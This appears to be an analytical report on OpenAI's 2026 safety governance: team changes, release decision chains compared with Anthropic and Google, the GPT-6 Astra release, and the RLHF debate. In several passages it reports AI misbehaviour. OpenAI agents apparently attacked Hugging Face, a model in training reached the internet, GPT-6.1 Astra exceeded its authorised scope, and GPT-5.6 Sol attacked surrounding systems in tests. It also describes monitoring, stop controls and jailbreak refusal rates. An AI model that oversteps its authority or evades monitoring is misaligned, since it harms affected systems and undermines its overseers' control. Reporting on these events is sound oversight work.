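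More recently, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to meet the release dates. The warning came months before the attack on Hugging Face, and so before the July merger, but possibly after the reported move in March.

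The attack is a poor test of the merger. By OpenAI's account, it ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Wired had reported the merger the day before the attack began, so Chen cannot have been reacting to the attack, and the new structure had hardly had time to cause or prevent it.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's reply, dated 18 August, in which a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the company's research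 leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published this reply.

Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided responsibility for catastrophic risks by subject among senior staff, but they dispute whether a Preparedness team still exists. TNW also reports that Scandinaro stayed at the company but now works on the implications of self-improving AI, a narrower job than the one he took in February. In its quoted reply, OpenAI does not mention him or say who, if anyone, now heads Preparedness.

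Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a team. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared this work, so there may not have been a single team to disband. If a dozen people in different groups report to Jain on catastrophic risk, OpenAI can call them the Preparedness team, and a former member can reasonably say that the team no longer exists. Staff lists from June and August would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published either.

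OpenAI's reply weakens one of TNW's criticisms. The original article said the decision about a critical threshold now belonged to senior people inside the teams shipping the product. If the subject leads report to Jain, they have a manager whose job is safety, even if they sit with engineers. But Jain works under Glaese, so the objection to putting safety inside research still stands.

The other criticism, that no single team has the whole picture, is harder to answer. Suppose the cyber lead finds that a model can break into many company networks if someone gives it the right tools, and another researcher finds that it sometimes looks for ways around its monitoring. Each result might be acceptable alone, but a model with both traits could attack a network without being told to and hide what it had done. A single Preparedness team could have been expected to put the results together. Now Jain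 or the Safety Advisory Group has to do it, and they depend on each lead to recognise which findings matter to the others.

TNW also gives the argument for dividing the work. If warnings go to a central risk team, the engineers who could act on them may never see them. A cyber specialist who works next to the people building the model can show them the problem the same day.

### What happened after the merger

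In August OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal. In September, after a model in training reached the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

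These delays suggest that safety staff could still delay work after the merger. But OpenAI might have paused under any organisation chart, because the attack on Hugging Face had become a worldwide story and members of Congress were demanding answers. TNW pointed out that OpenAI did not say who made the August decision, so it isn't clear whether safety staff asked for the pause or senior executives ordered it. A better test would be a delay that safety staff wanted and product managers opposed, at a time when nothing had recently gone wrong.

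Some evidence supports Chen's claim about earlier influence. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it. Both changes bring safety work into earlier stages. But they came after the attack, which would have been a strong reason to make them even if Heidecke had stayed and his teams had reported to someone else. Chen's argument from shorter release cycles is weaker for now because the company has slowed its releases.

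The September incident also showed a division between safety research and security that the merger may not have removed. The model reached the internet because the network was misconfigured, and security staff ordinarily handle network configuration. Moving safety researchers closer to the people who train models does little about such mistakes if security belongs to a different part of the company. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

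Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has recently argued for restraint, although critics of the merger tend to assume that research leaders will favour speed. In November he proposed that AI companies agree on limits to development and stay within them until researchers can better understand and monitor their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, and limits on every company would hurt OpenAI less than slowing down alone. Still, safety staff may do better under a research leader who shares their worries than under an independent manager who has no influence.

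The critics' strongest evidence may be OpenAI's dismissal of three safety and alignment researchers in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they had worked within the norms of the time and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

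Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, the dismissals meant losing Tomek Korbak, who had co-written its safety strategy, and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. If the remaining researchers cannot tell which conversations with outside experts are allowed, some will have fewer of them. That would weaken their position wherever they worked in the organisation, so it's not clear that the merger is to blame.

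### What departures and closures can show

The best-known figure on departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He told Fortune in August 2024 that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half in a few months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he also said some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. His figure covers people focused on long-term risks, not those who worked on the safety of current models. It also doesn't cover the period after 2024, when the company kept hiring.

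People also leave for different reasons. Leike complained directly about priorities when he left, Brundage wanted independence, and Candela wanted to write code again. Madry left in May 2026 to work on AI's effects on the economy and announced his return five months later. Safety staff were not the only ones to leave in 2026. OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. An unnamed source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*) that people saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. That explanation suits the company and would be hard to check from outside.

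Closing a team also matters less if its work continues elsewhere. OpenAI probably lost little ability to test models when it closed Mission Alignment. Closing Superalignment was more serious because the team did technical research on a problem that remains unsolved, and some of the people who knew most about it went to competitors. Leike's move to Anthropic hurt OpenAI, but perhaps not safety research as a whole.

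The departures still matter, because several people who knew the company well made similar complaints and had little to gain from doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company for fixing problems only after they appeared. Altman told the New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This suggests that some researchers left because they disagreed with him, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the tests they left behind.

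Changes in the work itself are better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year it had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report in which it described the tool as a frontier model. According to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, the company also dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned to perform better in dangerous fields. These reductions in what OpenAI tested or published all came more than a year before the July merger, so the merger did not cause them.

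Anyone trying to find out whether safety work got worse after July 2026 would need the same measurements from before and after. A good start would be the number of days testers had with each finished model and the tests they planned but could not complete. The company could also count how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one. A record of which serious problems its own staff found, and which ones customers or outside researchers found first, would be more revealing. Fewer testing days would not necessarily mean worse safety work, because a team that gets involved earlier may need less time at the end. But it would be a bad sign if the testing period fell from three weeks to one and outsiders began finding more serious faults.

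Some relevant evidence may come from four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. The team is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such attempts. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo's reports could therefore reveal weaknesses in the current work, but they will be less useful for judging the merger because nobody made the same assessment before July.

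### Who holds the safety posts now

| Post or area | Latest known holder | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | How she settles conflicts between the two |
| Head of safety | Saachi Jain | She was interim head in July; OpenAI called her "our head of safety" in August |
| Cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Separate leads under Jain | OpenAI's August reply did not name them |
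| Head of Preparedness | Unclear | Dylan Scandinaro took the post in February but has moved to other work |
| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear | Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in April 2025 and left the company in July 2026 |
| System cards | Unclear | David Robinson, who led the writing, resigned in October |
| Day-to-day security decisions | Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey | This comes from employees who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues |

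Scandinaro may be the self-improvement lead that OpenAI mentioned, since the subjects match, but the company has not said so. Agarwal may have handed over the role of Safety Advisory Group chair before she left, since the chair was supposed to change every year and her term would have ended in early 2026.

Madry is the most senior recent addition. He announced his return on 19 October (La Nación, *Prioridad central*, 2026) and said that safety had to become a central priority. Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him back to work on the pace and consequences of AI progress and on how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. Neither man gave him a formal title, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Madry used to head the Preparedness team and knows its work better than almost anyone. Because he now works directly with Pachocki, he may have more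 influence over the company's plans than he had in that role, but OpenAI has not said whether he has any authority over Jain's teams or over a release.

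## Who decides whether a model is trained further, used internally or released?

At OpenAI the chief executive has the final say on a release, although the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic has also given this decision to senior executives, while Google relies more on internal councils. The companies can be compared by who advises, who decides, who oversees and who holds a veto. Advisers interpret the evidence. A decision-maker chooses what to do and accepts the remaining risk. Overseers see the reasons for the decision and can question it, while someone with a veto can stop or reverse it. A committee can advise and oversee without having a veto.

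### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI describes its process in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. After automated tests on a new model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may include outside experts or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads the Safeguards Report, which includes an estimate of the risk that would remain. The SAG can then recommend release or ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

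All of this is advice, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Under the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster", so leadership can act without waiting for it. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If most members think a model's safeguards are too weak but the chair disagrees, the chair can recommend release anyway. If the chair sides with the members, the chief executive can still overrule the group and choose different members the following year.

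Giving one executive the final decision makes it clear who accepted the risk if a release goes badly, whereas committee members could each say they had relied on the others. An executive can also act quickly when a danger appears suddenly. But the same executive has to raise money and keep up with competitors, so the SAG's advice matters most when there are commercial reasons to reject it.

Leadership has some discretion over the safeguards themselves. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, it may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, although OpenAI decides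 whether it has met them.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. This lets staff find out when leadership has rejected the group's advice, but the public sees only what OpenAI publishes.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can check the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Unlike the SAG, which can only make recommendations, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework it can also review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision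 or order a different course.

Directors can veto only the decisions they know about. Under the original 2023 framework, the SAG's reports went to leadership and the board at the same time. Under the 2025 version, the SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, while the SSC has "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. The SSC would learn as much as before if it asked for every report, but it might learn about a problem too late if it waited for leadership to raise it.

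Kolter has testified in court that his committee formally requested a delay twice. His testimony shows that the committee has done more than receive briefings. But requesting a delay is weaker than ordering one, and whether two requests is many or few depends on how many releases the committee reviewed and how many of those worried its members.

Critics have two concerns about the committee's independence. Its members work part-time, so a director with another job may have only a few evenings to read a technical report that specialists spent weeks preparing. The committee also belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and some directors sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. They have to weigh delaying a release against the interests of the business they govern, although knowing the company's plans makes them less likely to be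 surprised by a launch. More staff of its own would help the committee review reports but wouldn't reduce the overlap between the boards.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and trustees

Anthropic's policy used to define the decision process more clearly. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead with a release, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither body had to approve it. The officer, Jared Kaplan, also helped oversee model development, so one of the two decision-makers had a direct interest in the outcome.

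Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy doesn't require it.

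When a policy permits a pause but doesn't require one, the person who wants to stop has to persuade the executives. Under a mandatory rule, a manager who wants to continue would have to show that the rule doesn't apply. The looser policy lets Anthropic respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds, and the company had already said in its 2024 review that it needed more flexibility. But the looser policy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has broken a promise.

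The new policy relies more on published documents. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates the combined risk from all the models it has deployed. This is sensible in principle, since an attacker can use an old model as easily as a new one. But these reports aren't tied to a single release, as the old Capability Reports were, so a lab could release a model in July and not cover it in a report until September. Anthropic has tried to address this delay, and version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, refines how the company updates its account of an individual model's risk between regular reports.

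The Long-Term Benefit Trust checks Anthropic's Risk Reports. It now has a formal right to regular briefings, as well as a new power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. If the trustees doubt a report's estimate of the danger from sabotage, for example, they can have outside experts examine it. Management still decides what to do about the model, even if the experts conclude that the estimate is far too low. The Trust influences that decision indirectly, through the board. Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Directors can replace the chief executive, but stopping a release that way would be slow.

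Anthropic's notes on the 2026 versions, up to May, do not mention any change to the Responsible Scaling Officer's role. The notes give more detail about what the company must publish than about who must approve a launch. Two of the company's biggest decisions of 2026 also seem to have depended on executives' judgement. Observer credits the decision to withhold Claude Mythos to Anthropic Labs, a product unit, and Dario Amodei announced the postponement of pretraining in an essay. Both decisions were cautious, but the same discretion would allow executives to make less cautious ones.

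### Google's councils

Google divides the work among more bodies. It has a Launch Review forum and an AGI Futures Council, and Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. Judging by their names, the Launch Review forum considers particular launches and the AGI Futures Council considers longer-term questions.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind may make a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. This body formally has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which only makes recommendations, because it can refuse approval. But the word "appropriate" leaves room to choose which body reviews the case, and senior executives sit on these councils. If a council's members all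 report to the person who wants the launch, they might approve releases that an adviser who can speak freely would recommend against.

| | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Safety and Security Committee | The decision-maker, the committee and the full board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, and outside reviewers if the Trust requests them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 policy; less clear since the rewrite | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Executives and the board; the Trust has no direct veto |
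| Google | Several councils and the Launch Review forum | The appropriate governance body, for models at a critical capability level | Unclear | The body that has to approve the safety case |

### Astra, from the first warning to release

OpenAI's decision process faced its hardest known test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before that Astra might be at the Critical level, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

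Under the Preparedness Framework, a definite Critical finding halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate protections. The framework is less clear about a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, for which it requires "extreme caution" and extra safeguards during development. OpenAI kept working on Astra but limited the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training and testing.

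*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring uses classifiers to check every token, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and adds about 20% to the computing power needed. If that increase applied evenly, a cluster would finish about five training runs in the time it previously took to finish six. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Someone therefore had the authority to give up substantial computing power for safety, an authority the Superalignment team apparently never had.

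OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that the company announced on 18 August to the attack on Hugging Face. Astra took no part in the attack, but the pause covered some of its training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. After studying smaller runs, OpenAI restarted its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical.

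The evidence had become much stronger since 7 August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and also found two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

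These results are alarming, but OpenAI still had to use judgement to reach its conclusion. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but the published examples cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. The threshold also refers to a model working without human intervention, but OpenAI didn't say how much the experts guided Astra. Waiting for perfect evidence would have been hard to justify, since the company would have had to treat Astra as less dangerous in the meantime.

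OpenAI's evidence on safeguards covered both misuse and the model's own behaviour. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI added classifiers and account monitoring. To test the model's behaviour, staff gave it extremely hard hacking tasks and left an opening to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Staff ran these tests without the usual protections, so the results reflect the model's own tendencies. But OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran, and Astra might behave differently when a situation looks less like a test.

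OpenAI decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* that the release began on 3 September. OpenAI at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also set Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. The company warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

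### What OpenAI has not disclosed about the decision

In its announcements of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI uses "we" for the company as a whole and does not mention the SAG, the chief executive's decision or the SSC.

| Question about Astra | Who had authority under the framework | What the two announcements disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Had it reached Critical? | The SAG assesses this; leadership has the final say | The company's conclusion and some of the test results |
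| Could training continue? | Leadership, after advice from the SAG | What the company paused and when the largest run restarted |
| Were the safeguards good enough for release? | The SAG assesses them; leadership accepts the remaining risk | The company's conclusion that they were |
| Did the board agree? | The SSC can review the decision and the board can reverse it | Nothing |

These disclosures are consistent with several accounts of the decision. The SAG may have recommended release, and everyone may have agreed. It may have wanted more testing and been overruled. Or leadership may have decided before the SAG finished its review, as the framework allows. The system card would look the same in each case, so an outsider can't tell from it which one happened, and therefore can't judge whether the decision chain works.

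It is unclear who chaired the SAG in August, after Sandhini Agarwal left. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a page with the SAG's recommendation, the name of the person who made the decision, and the date the SSC reviewed it. The page need not contain anything useful to an attacker. Publishing it might make SAG members more guarded, but the framework already lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendation.

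### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had abandoned a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November OpenAI named the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

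The two models had different problems. OpenAI thought Astra could do great damage if the wrong person used it but respected limits well, so the company could reduce the risk by controlling who had access to the dangerous skills. Restricting access works much less well for a model that exceeds its instructions, because even an honest customer might ask it to fix a program and find that it had changed something on another computer. Monitoring can catch some of these actions, but when OpenAI released Astra, it said monitoring could not replace good alignment.

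GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why a policy based on capability thresholds needs to cover how a model tends to behave. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure what a model can do. OpenAI considers a model's tendencies mainly in the Safeguards Report, where it can argue that the model is safe because it consistently follows instructions. That argument fails if tests show that the model often goes beyond its instructions, even if it is no better at hacking than the previous model. Staff would then need to rely on other protections, such as isolating the model, which are difficult to maintain for a product that millions of people use on their own computers.

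Shelving a model a few weeks before its release is expensive, so this decision is some evidence that test results can change OpenAI's plans. But it came shortly after the September incident in which a model in training reached the internet, when any company would have been unusually cautious. OpenAI has not said whether the SAG recommended the delay, whether leadership had wanted to go ahead, or whether the SSC was one of the bodies that asked for more time.

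### Decisions about training and internal use

When an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during testing, nobody was monitoring it. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lab that applies its strongest protections only to models it expects to be dangerous will sometimes underestimate a model and leave a dangerous one without them.

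Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters on any work that let them run code. The pause affected OpenAI's own researchers, not its customers. The researchers had to wait while engineers secured the environments, which the company said caused great cost and delay.

The 2025 framework already covered some internal use. If an agent was a substantial advance in capability, OpenAI had to assess it even if only staff would use it. OpenAI also had to protect against misaligned behaviour before using a model with High cyber capability on a large scale internally. The framework was less demanding about AI self-improvement. A model reached High in that category when it was as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career assistant, and the only protection listed for that level was security controls, mainly against theft. Yet such a model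 would have most of its effect inside the company, by speeding up the development of the next one.

By September OpenAI also wanted a check before training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical protections, how staff run the training, and how they investigate misaligned behaviour. Developers would have to argue that a run was safe before the model had learned from it. That is harder than testing a finished model, so the argument has to depend more on containment and monitoring than on how earlier versions behaved.

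OpenAI has built part of this requirement into its computers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, describes the company's 35-second stop control, the Control Room. Every research job has its own identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from the Control Room, and the request is denied if someone has stopped the job. Stopping a model takes 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If the Control Room breaks down, the models stop until it works again. OpenAI began with its frontier research and planned to extend this rule to the rest.

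Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A second model monitors each frontier model in training and can send the Control Room a command to stop the training. According to The Insider, OpenAI credits this monitor with detecting the September incident. It makes sense to let software stop a job without human approval, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only some time. Restarting is riskier and needs more thought. After the 11-day halt in September, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

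Earlier checks also require many more decisions. A lab might release five major models in a year but start hundreds of research jobs in a week. The SAG could spend a month on each release, but it couldn't read hundreds of safety cases every week. OpenAI will have to let less senior staff approve most of them, or accept one argument for a whole class of similar jobs. A shared argument is reasonable if the jobs are similar, but someone might attach last week's safety case to a job with one important difference, such as a new tool that can reach the network, and the approver might not notice.

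OpenAI leaves some flexibility about which decisions go to senior people. The SAG "may" review the company's safety determinations at each stage, and the SSC may oversee them, so a model could apparently move into internal use without either body looking at it. That would save time for a minor update, but OpenAI should say which changes are important enough to need SAG review.

### The missing revision of the Preparedness Framework

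OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by December 2026. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached that level without OpenAI publishing an update.

The gap matters because the 2025 version gives detailed examples of protections only for the High level and never specifies what Critical safeguards should be. When OpenAI restarted its largest run and then released Astra, it must have judged the new protections against some standard, but outsiders cannot check that standard or tell whether the company set it before or after seeing the results. If staff write a standard just before a planned release, they are more likely to choose one that the model meets than if they had written it earlier.

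When OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The September guidelines and the November account of its three stages added more detail on training and internal use. Read together, these documents cover a good deal of OpenAI's current practice, but they don't make clear which parts are binding or which document staff should follow where two differ.

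A delay could still produce a better policy. OpenAI learned a lot from Hugging Face and Astra in a few weeks, and a standard it rushed out in August might have needed replacing by October. A short interim rule for Critical models would have avoided most of this problem. It could have named the required protections and who had to approve them, and left the rest for the full revision.

### What scores for safety frameworks can measure

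*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tried to measure how much twelve companies commit themselves to in the safety frameworks they published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management principles in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Governance includes who owns a risk and how the company makes its decisions.

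A detailed scoring system makes it harder for a company to hide a missing commitment in a long document. Suppose two companies both promise in their frameworks that "leadership will carefully review" a dangerous model, but only one names who decides, what evidence that person must read, and what happens if the advisers object. A reader going by general impression might rate the two similarly, but separate criteria for risk ownership and decision protocols would show the difference. The total score still depends on how the criteria are weighted. A company could get a respectable total by doing well on identifying and testing for risks while leaving it unclear who can stop a launch, so its governance scores are worth checking separately.

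Scores based on documents can also overstate or understate how strict a company's process is in practice. OpenAI's framework names an advisory group, a decision-maker and a board committee with the power to intervene, so a scorer has good reason to give it credit, but couldn't tell from the document whether the advisory group met before OpenAI restarted the training run on 28 August. Another company might have a strict internal process and score badly because it published very little.

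The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, so a score from December 2025 describes rules it has since replaced. New laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account, which gives lawyers a reason to remove any promise the company might break. Low scores for vague commitments put some pressure on companies to make specific promises. Researchers could add to that pressure by taking one real decision, such as the release of Astra, and asking the company to show who carried out each step in its framework.

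## Can safety research be kept separate from work that makes models more capable?

Some safety research can be kept separate. Research that looks for a model's faults is fairly easy to tell apart from capability engineering, but research that trains a model to behave better usually improves the product as well. Labs have to decide which projects count as safety research, because otherwise a promise to spend a fixed share of computing power on it means little.

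### Anthropic's three categories

In an early attempt to separate safety research from capabilities work, Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorted the company's research into three categories. Capabilities research makes models better at any kind of task, for instance by improving the algorithms for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish this work, to avoid speeding up the field, but that it needed the resulting models to study. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests whether those methods really work and will keep working on stronger models. Anthropic compared alignment capabilities to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment science to a red team, which looks for holes in them.

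Anthropic wanted alignment work that improves training methods and alignment work that finds where they fail, because it didn't know how hard alignment would be. If alignment is fairly easy, better training methods will provide most of the benefit. If it is harder, a lab will depend more on people who can find where those methods fail. If it is nearly impossible, the same people will have to supply the evidence for halting development. That evidence would be unwelcome at a company that sells models, so alignment science needs funding that doesn't depend on pleasing customers.

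The weakest boundary in this scheme is between capabilities and alignment capabilities. Anthropic's definition of alignment capabilities includes making models more helpful, and the company acknowledged that such research was often economically valuable. By 2026 Anthropic listed its public research under different headings. A single Alignment team studied the risks of models and developed remedies for future ones. A separate Interpretability team examined how models work internally, and no team had "capabilities" in its name.

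Anthropic also argued in 2023 that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. A lab that accepts this argument has to build capable models in order to study them, which may push its competitors to move faster. In the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were already pushing each other in this way. The commenter had heard that Anthropic meant to stay near the front without leading, yet thought Claude had been ahead of other public models when it came out. Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap with public models was smaller. Both accounts could be right, since Claude could still have been ahead when it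 was released.

### How an alignment method became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that began in alignment research and was then used in products. People compare answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like an answer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method appealed to alignment researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write down a rule for it.

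Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, described its history in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising models whose work people cannot easily judge. His alignment team got it working on language models and refined it until it seemed ready for production. Some members then started applying it in production, without having to change the basic technique, and their effort became a separate product team under Ryan Lowe.

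Christiano defended his work on RLHF mainly by arguing that researchers have to solve basic problems before harder ones. If nobody has built RLHF, it is hard to convince anyone that it will fail in subtle ways. More ambitious proposals, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, also rely on the same components. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought other people would have developed it before long.

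One commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational design and easy access, and thought that imitation training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect. The disagreement narrowed when the commenter explained that total AI investment might be $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. A later reply estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

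The evidence for either side was thin. OpenAI had released two similar models shortly before, one trained on highly rated examples and the other with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but the models may have been trained on different data. The commenter later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a system without RLHF that behaved too badly to be a viable product, but that example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

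Another commenter pointed out that if someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, that reduces the benefit of Christiano's work as much as the harm. Someone replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well. The two sides needed to compare how large the benefit and the harm were, but nobody had an estimate of the safety benefit to set against the one to four weeks.

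Anthropic sided with Christiano. It said that RLHF was safety research because later methods built on it, and that profitable alignment work might encourage other developers to invest in safety. Even if both claims are right, they may not help a manager decide which team's budget should pay for the next improvement to RLHF.

### Measuring safety separately from capability

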